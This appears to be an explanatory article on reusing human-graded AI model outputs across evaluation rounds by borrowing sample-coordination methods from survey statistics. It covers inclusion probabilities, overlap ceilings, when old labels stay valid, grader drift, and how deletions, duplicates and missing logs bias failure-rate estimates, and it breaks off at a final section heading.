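# Reusing human-graded model outputs in a new evaluation set: sample coordination for deployment traffic

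## What sample coordination is and what it offers an evaluator

Sample coordination is a group of methods in survey statistics for drawing two or more random samples so that they share more or fewer units than independent draws would. Every unit still enters each sample with the probability that the planners chose for that sample. National statistical offices use these methods mainly for business surveys, where coordination affects how often the same firm receives a questionnaire. The methods could also help anyone who pays people to grade an AI system's outputs and regularly needs a newly graded sample.

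*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes expert human ratings as costly and difficult to scale. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that a deployed system's conversations have already taken place, so the only remaining cost is reviewing and grading them. An evaluator who draws a completely new set for each evaluation pays that cost in full every time.

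Suppose an assistant produces one million outputs in any 90-day period. Its evaluator has drawn 1,500 of them at random, and people have graded each one as a pass or a failure. The evaluator now needs a new set of 1,500. If it is drawn independently of the old one, almost all 1,500 outputs will need grading, even if hundreds of the already graded outputs would have served just as well. Sample coordination is a way to draw a new set that is equally random but includes as many of the graded outputs as possible.

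### Units, probabilities and weights

A unit is what the evaluator samples and grades, here one logged output with its prompt and context. The sampling frame is the list of units from which the evaluator draws the sample, here the log of one million outputs. A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample, which the design fixes before the draw. In the example, it is 1,500 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0015, for every output.

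Items need not all have the same probability of being sampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that favours content with many views and a high risk score. Violations are rare, so a uniform sample would catch few of them. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's probability above zero, even if the item has no score yet.

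Unequal chances distort a plain average, and weighting corrects the distortion. The standard tool is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. It divides each sampled unit's value by that unit's inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated total = sum, over the sampled units, of yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is the grade of unit i (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and pᵢ is its inclusion probability. In the running example, each graded output has a weight of 1/0.0015, so it represents about 667 outputs in the log. If 60 of the 1,500 are failures, the estimate is 40,000 failures in the million outputs, or 4%.

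A frame of three outputs shows why the weights work. Outputs A and C are failures and B is a pass, so the true number of failures is 2. The design always includes A and uses a coin toss to choose between B and C. The inclusion probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and their weights are 1, 2 and 2.

- If the coin picks B, the estimate is 1 + 0 = 1 failure.
- If the coin picks C, the estimate is 1 + 2 = 3 failures.

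The two estimates average 2, the true number of failures, though neither equals 2. An evaluator who ignored the weights would report a failure rate of 1/2 in one case and 1 in the other, which averages 3/4 instead of the true 2/3. The weighted estimate is correct on average for a frame of any size, because unit i contributes yᵢ / pᵢ with probability pᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is yᵢ.

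The average in this argument is over the samples that the design might have produced. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses the estimator to count a language model's correct and incorrect classifications, requires the model's predictions and the context it receives to stay fixed from draw to draw. Logged outputs meet this condition because they are already recorded, but an evaluator who reran the prompts and graded the new answers would be measuring something else.

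### What "representative" means

In survey statistics, a sample is representative of a population if every unit in the population had a known, nonzero inclusion probability. Weighting then gives approximately unbiased estimates for the whole population. "Representative" here describes how the sample was drawn, so a random set of 1,500 outputs is still representative if it happens to contain too many coding questions. The confidence interval accounts for this chance variation.

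Engineers often use "representative" differently, to mean that a set resembles the traffic. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 100,000 monthly queries to a company's internal language models. They measured representativeness as the statistical distance between the benchmark and the traffic on four features: the model queried, prompt length, the internal service that sent the query, and task type. Much of this traffic is near-copies of a few templates, so their sampler gives each template places in proportion to the square root of its count. A template with 10,000 queries gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than the hundred times as many it would get in a proportional sample. Within each template, the sampler greedily picks queries that differ from one another.

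This is a sensible choice for comparing models on varied prompts, and Tsymboi and colleagues report far more diversity than with random sampling. But it is not a sound way to estimate how often the deployed model fails. A greedy rule provides no inclusion probabilities to weight by, and a close match on four features does not guarantee a match on a fifth, such as whether the answer was wrong.

The other common reason an output gets graded is a suspected problem, such as a user complaint, a filter's flag, or something odd that a reviewer noticed. Kawano and colleagues imitated this selection with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then estimated average satisfaction as if the draw had been random. Larger samples did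 not remove the bias, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time. In the running example, only the 1,500 randomly drawn outputs are a starting point for coordination, because the inclusion probabilities of graded complaints are unknown, however many there are.

### Overlap and its ceiling

The overlap of two samples is the number of units they share. Two samples are coordinated if the draw of one depends on the draw of the other. Positive coordination makes the expected overlap larger than it would be under independent draws, and negative coordination makes it smaller.

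Two independent samples from a large frame have almost no outputs in common. If the evaluator draws twice independently from the same million outputs, each output has a 0.0015 × 0.0015 chance of landing in both samples, so the expected overlap is 2.25 outputs.

How much better could a coordinated draw do? Write pᵢ for unit i's inclusion probability in the old sample and qᵢ for its probability in the new one. Whenever the unit is in both samples it is, among other things, in the old one, so the chance of its being in both cannot exceed pᵢ. For the same reason it cannot exceed qᵢ. The joint chance is therefore at most the smaller of the two. The expected overlap is the sum of these joint chances over all units, which gives

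expected overlap ≤ sum, over all units, of min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

The right-hand side is the overlap ceiling. Matei and Skinner derive it this way in *Optimal Sample Coordination Using Controlled Selection* and call it the "absolute upper bound". A unit missing from one of the two frames has probability zero there, so it adds nothing to the sum.

For the assistant, the ceiling depends first on how far the 90-day window has moved. The figures below assume even traffic and 1,500 places in each sample.

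| New window starts | Outputs in both windows | Expected overlap, independent draws | Overlap ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1,500 |
| 30 days later | about 667,000 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 60 days later | about 333,000 | 0.75 | 500 |
| 90 days later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coordination is useful in the rows between the first and the last. In the first row, the frame and the probabilities are unchanged, so the evaluator can keep the old set. In the last row, no method can save any grading, because no old output belongs to the new period.

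Changing the design also lowers the ceiling on expected overlap. Suppose the window stays the same, but the evaluator now wants 600 of the 1,500 places to go to the 100,000 medical outputs, which previously had an expected 150. Their inclusion probability rises from 0.0015 to 0.006, while that of the other 900,000 outputs falls to 0.001. Summing the smaller of the old and new probabilities over all outputs gives a ceiling of 150 + 900 = 1,050. On average, at least 450 medical outputs will need new labels.

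Not every design can reach its ceiling. *The Maximization and Minimization of Sample Overlap Problems* (Ernst, 1999) gives an example with five units, of which the new sample takes one. The ceiling is 0.88, but the best possible procedure achieves only 0.70 because the old sample has a 0.3 probability of containing none of the five. Independent selection achieves 0.216. *Sample coordination methods and systems for establishment surveys* (Matei and Smith, 2022) lists simple random sampling, the design the assistant uses, among the few that can reach the ceiling, provided that each unit keeps a permanent random number. This number is assigned once and used in every later draw.

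### Why statistical offices want overlap

The idea goes back to the statistician Nathan Keyfitz, who in 1951 published a procedure for changing selection probabilities while keeping as many of the selected units as possible. Brewer, Early and Joyce introduced permanent random numbers in 1972. Statistics Sweden built a coordination system around such numbers in the 1970s, and according to Matei and Smith, roughly half of its business surveys used it in 2017. Computer scientists later used coordinated samples to summarise and compare very large data sets such as web traffic logs, as *What You Can Do with Coordinated Samples* (Cohen and Kaplan, 2013) recounts. The subject has also gone by names like "overlapping maps" and "optimal integration of surveys", which makes it harder for outsiders to find.

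One reason for overlapping samples was to save money. Some household surveys select geographic areas and then people within them. Ernst says overlap reduces the cost of hiring new interviewers, which a newly selected area may require, and of the extra introductory interview that each newly selected respondent needs. Similarly, Sunter (1989), in *Updating size measures in a probabilities proportional to size without replacement (PPSWOR)*, notes that an office that has already mapped its sampled areas, listed their contents and recruited enumerators would like to keep those areas when the size figures used to set the selection probabilities change.

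Offices also want good estimates of change. If an unusually large firm is in both samples, it pushes both estimates in the same direction, and much of its effect cancels out when the office subtracts one estimate from the other.

Sometimes an office wants the reverse and uses negative coordination, which steers a new survey away from firms that are already in another one. This spreads the burden of filling in forms, which firms dislike. With either kind of coordination, each sample is still valid by itself because it is a random selection with the required design. *A review and evaluation of the use of longitudinal approaches* (2019) counts this as the major advantage of coordination for business surveys.

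### Asking again and copying a label

When a graded output stays in the sample, the evaluator can normally copy the old label instead of having the output graded again, because its text has not changed. A statistical office, by contrast, sends a new questionnaire to a business that stays in the sample, to learn what it sold this quarter. The office saves the cost of recruiting the business but still pays for the new answers.

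The saving is correspondingly larger. If the assistant's window has moved by 30 days and the new set reaches the ceiling, about 1,000 of its 1,500 units are retained units, which already have a grade. The other 500 or so are fresh units, which have no earlier label, so the evaluator pays to grade only about a third of the set.

The drawback is that a copied label contains no new information. Any mistake the first grader made carries over into the new estimate, and if the grading instructions have since become stricter, the old labels reflect an outdated standard. Survey practice offers little guidance here, because businesses correct their own outdated figures when they answer a survey again.

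Because their grades are copied, retained outputs also give no direct evidence of change over time, unlike retained businesses, which may report higher sales than last year. Any difference between the old and new failure rates must come from outputs that entered or left the sample, or from changed weights.

### Has anyone used it to evaluate AI outputs?

Sample coordination has apparently not yet been used to evaluate language-model outputs. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no example, although probability sampling is already used in AI evaluation, as the work of Kawano and colleagues shows. Applying these well-established survey methods to graded outputs is still a proposal.

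The nearest precedent comes from web search. A search company checks its engine by having people judge the results for a sample of queries, and a judgment stays usable as long as the same query returns the same result. In *Stable and Semi-stable Sampling Approaches for Continuously Used Samples* (2022), Astrakhantsev, Chittajallu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed that each query keep its random number from one month's sample to the next. They tested this on Bing search logs, using samples of 1,000 queries from a 12-month window that moved forward a month at a time. Consecutive samples shared 94.1% of their queries for image search and 95.1% for the main results page, compared with 0.24% and 3.1% for independent draws. They wrote that they knew of no other algorithm with these properties, and they cited none of the survey literature on coordination, although survey statisticians had by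 then been reusing random numbers for fifty years.

An evaluator can expect less overlap than those percentages suggest. One difference is that people repeat search queries, whereas a logged output occurs once. But Astrakhantsev and colleagues note that image search behaves almost like a population of queries that each occur once, so recurrence explains only a small part of the image-search figure. Most of the overlap came from the long window and the small step, since a 12-month window that moves by one month keeps eleven twelfths of its span, or about 92%. The assistant's 90-day window, moved by 30 days, keeps two thirds.

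## Deciding which old labels are still valid

A label is a verdict on one output by particular people using a particular version of the grading instructions, or rubric. Sampling theory takes that verdict as given. In the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, yᵢ is a number attached to unit i, and the proof that the estimate is correct on average holds even if half of those numbers are out of date, in which case the evaluator has an unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity.

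In the earlier example, the assistant's window moves by 30 days, leaving about 1,000 retained units and 500 fresh ones. Suppose the rubric has become stricter in the meantime, so that 6% of outputs would fail instead of 4%. If the evaluator copies the old labels, the set will contain about 40 failures among the retained units and 30 among the fresh ones, or 70 in 1,500 (4.7%). This is not the failure rate under either rubric, and the confidence interval does not account for the error.

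The evaluator has to check whether each retained output's label is still valid. If it is not, the output stays in the sample and someone grades it again. Dropping the output would change the inclusion probabilities, and outputs with outdated labels are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

### The same output under the same or a revised rubric

A logged output does not change, so copying its old label is safe if the rubric has not changed either. Graders would be applying the same rubric to the same text, so a new label could differ from the old one only because graders are inconsistent.

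Revising a rubric changes what a score means, and sometimes the scores don't show the change. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling a change in an AI system from a change in its LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs), compares two scoring prompts with the same 0-to-4 scale. The second adds, among other things, "when torn between two adjacent scores always choose the lower", so a stored 3 means something different under each prompt.

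Adjusting old scores by a fixed amount does not correct for a change in label definitions, because the change can raise a model's score on some items and lower it on others. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) applied stricter label definitions to ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and rescored several models. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 78.83% to 81.91% on one subset of images and fell from 70.68% to 65.23% on another.

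Some old labels remain valid when a rubric revision can change verdicts in only one direction. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses similar reasoning for automated statistical analysts. An update that can only turn a rejection into a deferral, such as a new reason for human review, needs no new validation because it cannot add false rejections. Similarly, if a rubric revision only adds reasons to fail an output, every old failure is still a failure. Among the 1,000 retained units, that saves 40 gradings, since the 960 passes must be regraded. A revision that only removes reasons to fail saves 960 gradings, because every old pass is still a pass.

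The second saving can bias the failure rate downward. Graders do not always repeat their verdicts, so if they re-grade only the 40 failures, a few will become passes by chance, while no one rechecks the mistaken passes. If graders repeat a "fail" verdict 90% of the time, the measured failure rate falls from 4.0% to 3.6% even if the revision affected none of these outputs. Also re-grading a random sample of the passes would show how large this effect is.

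If the evaluator stores a verdict for each criterion as well as the overall grade, graders need to revisit only the criteria that change. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes grading of this kind, in which an answer is checked against a list of "nuggets", or facts that it should contain.

An LLM judge may not be reliable enough to convert the old labels to the new rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench, leaving the responses unchanged but reversing the meaning of the grading criterion. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A judge like this would mostly reproduce the old labels and hide the effect of the revision. Stronger judges may do better, but the evaluator needs some human grades under the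 new rubric to find out.

Criteria can also change while the written rubric stays the same. According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people often work out what they want from an answer by reading many answers, a process Shankar and colleagues named "criteria drift". A sensible precaution is to give the rubric a new version number whenever graders receive a clarification.

### The same prompt answered by a new model

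When a company replaces its model, evaluators often run the old prompts through the new model. The old labels do not apply to the new answers. If evaluators copied the old labels prompt by prompt, the new model would receive exactly the old model's failure rate, whatever it wrote.

The evaluator also cannot assume that an update changed only what its developers intended. *Knowing When Not to Reuse* (2026) examined 24 training updates, each compared with a matched control. Thirteen did not improve the skill they targeted, and only three of the other eleven also improved both measures of instruction following. One update, aimed at writing database queries, gained 2.25 points on that skill but lost 22.74 and 18.71 points on the two instruction-following measures.

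Even a stable average score would not justify copying individual labels. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reanalysed data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score typically moved by only 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved by 6.8 points on average, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A model update could likewise leave the overall failure rate unchanged while moving failures from coding questions to medical ones.

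Much of the evaluation does carry over, however. Reynolds argues that task definitions, rules for including cases, reference standards and scoring procedures can often be reused after an update, while claims about outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. Prompts can also be reused, provided they still resemble what users ask. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a company that used the same 532 prompts to test two versions of a model that generates 3D objects. Its labellers graded each version's outputs separately.

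*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes changes to the service, to how people use it and to the scoring standard, and notes that each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. For a graded sample, a change to the service means there are new outputs to grade, a change in use alters the population the sample should represent, and a change in the scoring standard affects the labels themselves.

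Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 published evaluations and found that only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono holds that a dated result remains evidence about the system tested but supports narrower conclusions as systems change. For important claims, he proposes a "sentinel bridge," a small set of cases chosen in advance for testing on the successor, such as difficult items and serious failure modes. This could give early warning of a change, but it cannot estimate a failure rate because the cases are hand-picked. Iacono leaves open whether such small sets predict the results of full reruns.

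The old labels also remain true of the old outputs. If the company replaced its model halfway through the 90 days, labels from before the switch still help estimate how often the assistant failed over those 90 days, but not how often the new model fails.

### Identical and nearly identical answers

An old label is valid for a new model's output only if the new model writes exactly the same answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused labels this way in *What the Middleman Delivers*, which tested services that resell access to language models. They put the same factual questions to many services and grouped identical answers to each question, ignoring capital letters and spacing. In their second round, two of the authors graded 234 distinct answers, fewer than a fifth of the total, and the other 1,011 answers took their labels from identical ones.

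Short factual answers repeat far more often than a typical assistant's output, so most evaluators will be able to reuse fewer labels. The prompt and the earlier conversation also have to match, because "Yes" can be right after one question and wrong after another. Ignoring differences in spacing is safe for city names but not for Python code, where indentation affects what a program does.

Copying can also turn one wrong verdict into several wrong labels. In Wu and colleagues' second round, each graded answer supplied more than four further labels on average. When a label will have many copies, it is worth the extra work to have two people grade each distinct answer and settle their disagreements, as Wu and colleagues did.

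The evaluator should draw the sample before looking for matches among the already graded outputs. A matched output is still a separate unit with its own inclusion probability, and the match only removes the need to grade it. Choosing outputs because they have a match would favour short, routine answers, which probably fail at a different rate from the rest.

Near-identical answers are harder, and no published study appears to measure how often their labels agree. Two answers about a medicine may differ only in the dose, with one giving 5 mg and the other 50 mg. A similarity score would rate them as almost the same, although one could be a serious failure. People's judgments of whether two answers are close enough are also uncertain. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated the same pair of responses again after a delay gave exactly the same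 rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and for similarity in meaning in 19 of 24. Until an evaluator has tested a matching rule against human grades on its own traffic, it should grade near-identical answers separately.

### Longer conversations and answers that go out of date

Suppose graders assessed the third answer in a conversation, and the user later returned and continued the conversation. No published study appears to cover this case either, but whether the old label is still valid depends largely on how the unit is defined. If the unit is one output with the context that preceded it, the label still holds because neither the third answer nor its context has changed. The later answers are new units. If the unit is the whole conversation, the old label describes only an unfinished version, and someone has to grade the conversation again.

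Reynolds recommends describing what an evaluation covers by its object, population, conditions, outcome and period, and treating a mismatch in any of them as a gap that needs evidence. Here the mismatch is likely to be in the outcome. A grade for whether the third answer was correct doesn't show whether the conversation solved the user's problem, or vice versa.

Later turns can also influence graders. If the user later says that the suggested code crashed, a grader who reads this may fail an answer that an earlier grader passed. To keep labels comparable, graders of single outputs should see only the output and what came before it.

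Similarly, an assistant that correctly named a country's prime minister in March may appear wrong in June. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the reference answers in several factual benchmarks against current information and found that between 24.19% and 63.78% of the time-sensitive items were outdated by 19 July 2025. Scoring against these outdated answers marked correct responses as wrong and penalized newer models more, because they gave up-to-date answers more often.

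For logged outputs, the rubric can keep most labels from becoming outdated by requiring that an answer be correct as of the day the assistant gave it. Later changes in the facts then don't invalidate the label, although a grader working months later has to look up the facts for that day. If the rubric instead uses the facts at the time of grading, as it might for help pages that users will keep reading, the label is valid only until those facts change.

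| Situation | Does the old label hold? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same logged output, same rubric | Yes | Copy the label |
| Same output, revised rubric | Only if the revision cannot change the verdict | Re-grade the rest, plus a random share of the copied labels |
| Same prompt, different answer from a new model | No | Grade the new answer; reuse the prompt and rubric |
| Identical answer, prompt and context | Yes, under the same rubric and facts | Copy after an exact match |
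| Nearly identical answer | Unknown | Grade it separately |
| Longer conversation, unit is one output | Yes, for outputs already graded | Treat later outputs as new units |
| Longer conversation, unit is the conversation | No | Grade the whole conversation again |
| Date-dependent answer, judged by the facts on its own date | Yes | Copy the label |
| Date-dependent answer, judged by today's facts | Until the facts change | Check the facts, and re-grade if they have changed |

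### How much graders change between rounds

Even if the rubric stays fixed, graders may become stricter or more lenient on average. This drift makes old and new labels differ for reasons unrelated to the outputs, whereas inconsistency that is the same in every round affects old and new labels alike.

For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, without telling them that one human-written idea would appear in both. The two sets of ratings for that idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's score had to move by about 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale to count as a real change.

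The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points between rounds. The rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -0.12 to 1.01), but it was large enough to affect the study's result. A system tuned on the first round's ratings selected new AI-generated ideas for the second, and these scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. The improvement disappeared when Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. Research ideas are unusually hard to judge, so graders who check answers against a clear rubric may well be more consistent.

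*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports somewhat better consistency for a different task, ranking the sections of 50 research papers. Human annotators chose the same top section in both rounds 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 92% of the time, but the paper warns that a consistent model may repeat the same bias.

Changing the graders adds another source of disagreement. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a human evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors, and fewer than 51% of the examples received the same verdict as in the original study. Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), human agreement averaged 0.61 across seven more reliable annotation tasks and 0.28 across seven less reliable ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator therefore cannot rely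 on a drift or error rate from someone else's study. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which followed people evaluating language-model answers over three rounds, also reported drift and disagreement, but not how large they were. Its evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, even if the references were not credible.

Ruan and colleagues, from the gaming company Roblox and the University of California, Berkeley, analysed data in which the labeller pool changed between rounds. Two labellers who had graded the older model's outputs did not grade the newer model's, and those who stayed did different shares of the work. The labellers also differed widely in quality, and their rates of agreement with an expert ranged from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

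A shift in how much grading each labeller does can create an apparent trend by itself. For example, one labeller might fail 3% of a set of outputs and another might fail 6% of the same set. If the lenient labeller does 80% of the grading in the first round and 20% in the second, the reported failure rate rises from 3.6% to 5.4% without any change in the outputs.

A stable pool of labellers can still be wrong. In the same 3D-object data, the defect rate was 11% by the labellers' majority vote but about 24% by the expert's labels. Ruan and colleagues' HERO method uses past expert labels to correct for such errors.

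Copying old labels reduces the effect of grader drift on the estimate. If graders have become stricter by 1.5 percentage points and only 500 of the 1,500 units get new grades, the estimate rises by about 0.5 points instead of 1.5. The evaluator can measure the drift by having today's graders re-grade some retained outputs without seeing the old verdicts.

### What to store with each label

None of these checks is possible unless the evaluator recorded how each label came about, and public reporting suggests that many do not. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined published results for thousands of models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Six items are essential for reusing labels:

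- A hash of the output, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. A separate hash of the prompt and context lets the evaluator confirm that a match is complete. The text itself is still necessary for re-grading.
- The model version, as a dated identifier together with the system prompt, retrieval settings and other configuration. Only 7 of the 40 evaluations in Iacono's audit gave an identifier that precise. A product name is not enough: Wu and colleagues found that 9 of 20 resellers gave measurably different answers from the official service for at least one model sold under the same name.
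- The rubric version, with the verdict on each criterion and any clarifications that the graders had received.
- The grader, under a stable code that also shows whether it was a person or an LLM judge. If two graders disagreed, both original verdicts belong in the record alongside the final one.
- The date of the output and the date of the grading, since the first determines which facts apply and the second shows which period of grading the label comes from.
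- The original inclusion probability, along with the sample in which the unit was drawn.

The inclusion probability is the easiest of these to lose. For a uniform sample, the evaluator can work it out later from the size of the log. But in a design like Pinterest's, it depends on an item's views and risk score on the day of the draw, and both may have changed by the next round. Without the original probability, the label may still be valid, but the evaluator can no longer weight the old sample or calculate its maximum overlap with a new one.

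## Defining the sampling frame when traffic keeps changing

A label can't be reused in the new sample if its output is no longer in the sampling frame, even if the label is still valid. Survey statisticians developed sample coordination for lists whose entries last for years, but an assistant produces each output only once.

### A register of firms and a log of outputs

A business register is a statistical office's list of the firms in a country, and it changes as firms open, close, split and merge. Grafström and Matei (2018), in *Coordination of spatially balanced samples*, call such changes an important problem for coordination. They write that the usual solution is to define an overall population of all the units that ever existed. Closed firms stay in it with an inclusion probability of zero. Offices can also use a fixed copy of the list for a while. Matei and Smith report that Statistics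 Sweden works from "frozen" copies of its register, with four versions a year.

These devices work because most firms survive from one draw to the next. If 2% of the firms in a register close each quarter and as many new ones open, the overlap ceiling for a sample of 1,500 firms is 1,470 after one quarter and about 1,000 after five years. For the assistant's traffic, the ceiling falls to 1,000 after 30 days and to zero after 90.

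An evaluator could define an overall population for logged outputs too, but this would not raise the ceiling. At one million outputs every 90 days, that population would grow by about four million a year, and only the latest million could enter the next sample.

### How far the window can move

If a window of L days moves forward by s days between draws and traffic is even, a share 1 − s/L of the old window's outputs is also in the new one. Each of those outputs has the same inclusion probability in both draws, so for a sample of n units

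overlap ceiling = n × (1 − s/L), or zero if s is greater than L

Once the window has moved by its full length, no method can keep an old label without changing the target. An evaluator who added 500 old outputs to the new set would be estimating the failure rate of a mixture of two periods. Labels from outside the window may still be useful as supporting data for an estimate, but they cannot be part of the sample.

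The window also limits how many times a label can be reused. With a 90-day window that moves forward 30 days between draws, an output is in the frame for three consecutive draws and then leaves permanently.

A longer window means less grading but older evidence. The table assumes 1,500 places and a draw every 30 days. The last column also assumes that a model update raised the failure rate from 4% to 8% exactly 30 days before the draw.

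| Window | Overlap ceiling | New labels per draw | Average age of outputs | Expected estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 1,500 | 15 days | 8.0% |
| 90 days | 1,000 | 500 | 45 days | 5.3% |
| 180 days | 1,250 | 250 | 90 days | 4.7% |
| 365 days | about 1,377 | about 123 | about 183 days | 4.3% |

With a year-long window, the evaluator would probably miss the update. The estimate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for 1,500 outputs extends about one point either way. Reporting the latest 30 days separately would show the change more clearly, but only about 123 of the graded outputs would come from that period.

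Uneven traffic lowers the ceiling further. If a customer starts an automated job that adds 500,000 outputs to the new window, the evaluator fills the same 1,500 places from 1.5 million outputs. Each output's inclusion probability falls from 0.0015 to 0.001, and the ceiling for a 30-day move drops from 1,000 to 667. The evaluator can restore the ceiling by giving the job a separate sample and keeping 1,500 places for everything else, but must then grade the extra sample.

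### Outputs that are missing from the log

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their data. Their outputs never enter the frame, so no sample from the log can represent them. The resulting bias is

bias = missing share × (failure rate in the log − failure rate among missing outputs)

If 20% of outputs are missing from the log, and 8% of the missing outputs are failures compared with 4% of the logged ones, the true failure rate is 4.8% and the estimate is too low by 0.8 percentage points. Grading more logged outputs narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error. The gap probably matters, because customers who insist on agreements that keep their outputs out of the log are likely to handle confidential material and may use the assistant for different work than other customers do.

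Household surveys have the same problem. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990) reports an estimated 23% undercoverage of Hispanic males aged 14 and over in the Current Population Survey. One remedy it lists is to define the target population as whatever the frame covers. For the assistant, the evaluator would report a failure rate "for customers whose outputs we store". Extending the claim to the other customers would require data from them. They could, for example, grade a random sample on their own systems and send back only the counts.

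A log that someone else has already filtered can have less obvious gaps. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the sample behind the company's public statistics on ChatGPT use. The sample excludes enterprise messages, users who opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may suit a study of ordinary use, but an evaluator who used the same sample to estimate how often a model helps with harmful requests would miss the banned accounts, where such requests are probably most common.

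OpenAI draws from a table that is itself a sample, taken at a rate that changes over time, and adjusts its weights to account for this. Suppose the assistant's log kept one output in 10 for the first 45 days and one in 20 for the next 45. Without an adjustment, the first half would count twice as much as the second. If the failure rates were 3% and 5% respectively, the estimate would be 3.7% instead of 4%. The inclusion probability stored with each label should therefore be the output's chance of entering the log multiplied by its chance of being selected from the log.

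### Deleted and late records

Users also delete conversations, and they may be more likely to delete the ones that went badly. If they delete 10% of the assistant's 40,000 failures and 2% of its 960,000 passes, the log keeps 36,000 failures among 976,800 outputs, and the measured failure rate falls from 4% to 3.7%. The evaluator cannot grade deleted text but can use the number of deletions to bound the original rate. Here users deleted 23,200 outputs, so the original rate was between 3.6% (if none of them was a failure) and 5.9% (if all of them were).

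Deletions can also create a false trend. Users have had up to 90 days to delete the oldest outputs in the window but only a few days to delete the newest. If users delete failures faster than passes, the older weeks will show a lower failure rate, and the assistant will appear to be getting worse even if its true failure rate is constant.

If a user deletes an output after graders have assessed it, privacy rules may require the evaluator to discard the text and perhaps the label. Even if the rules allow the evaluator to keep the label, the evaluator should remove the output from the sample because it is no longer in the frame. Otherwise, deleted outputs would appear only in the retained part of the sample and not in the fresh part.

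Other records arrive late. A customer that produces 5% of all outputs might upload its logs a month after writing them. If the evaluator closed the frame on the last day of a 90-day window, it would lack a third of that customer's outputs, or about 1.7% of the total. The estimate would then underweight the customer, especially its most recent use. Waiting a month before drawing the sample fixes this but delays the result. Defining the window by arrival date avoids the delay and puts each record in exactly one window, but the sample then describes the outputs that arrived during those 90 days, some of which the assistant wrote before the window began.

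Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, it should save a copy of the frame at each draw, as Sweden does with its frozen register. The copy needs only identifiers, dates and inclusion probabilities. With it, the evaluator can tell whether an output was in the old frame but not selected, or arrived afterwards and had no chance of selection.

### Duplicates and automated traffic

If a log lists the same output twice, that output has about twice the intended chance of selection. The bias depends on which outputs are duplicated. Suppose 40,000 of 1,000,000 outputs are failures, and timeouts make the software save a quarter of the failures twice but none of the passes. The log then contains 50,000 failures among 1,010,000 entries, and the estimated failure rate is almost 5% instead of 4%.

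Exact duplicates are common in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models by people who received free access in exchange for sharing their data. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes removing duplicate conversations from a version with 3,199,860 entries, which left 2,869,082, a reduction of about 10%.

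Some chat software also creates duplicates by resending the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so an early answer appears in many later records. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) simulated this with 5,000 WildChat conversations and found that about 80% of the resulting data was repetition. The median conversation had 48%, and the overall share was higher because long conversations contribute most of the repeated text. A frame built from every answer in every record would list the first answer of a ten-answer conversation ten times and the last answer once. The evaluator should list each answer once, from the record of the request that produced it.

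Automated traffic contains real model outputs, even though programs sent the prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a single prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes late in the WildChat data, driven by templated prompts for tasks such as translation. To avoid most of them, it used only conversations from before September 2024.

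Leaving such traffic out makes sense in a study of how people converse, but it changes what the failure rate measures. Suppose 4% of the assistant's million outputs fail. If an automated job accounts for 200,000 of those outputs and fails 0.5% of the time, the failure rate for the outputs people requested is 4.9%. An evaluator needs to decide before the draw whether to include automated traffic and apply the same rule in every round, or a change in filtering will look like a change in quality.

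### Conversations that grow or split

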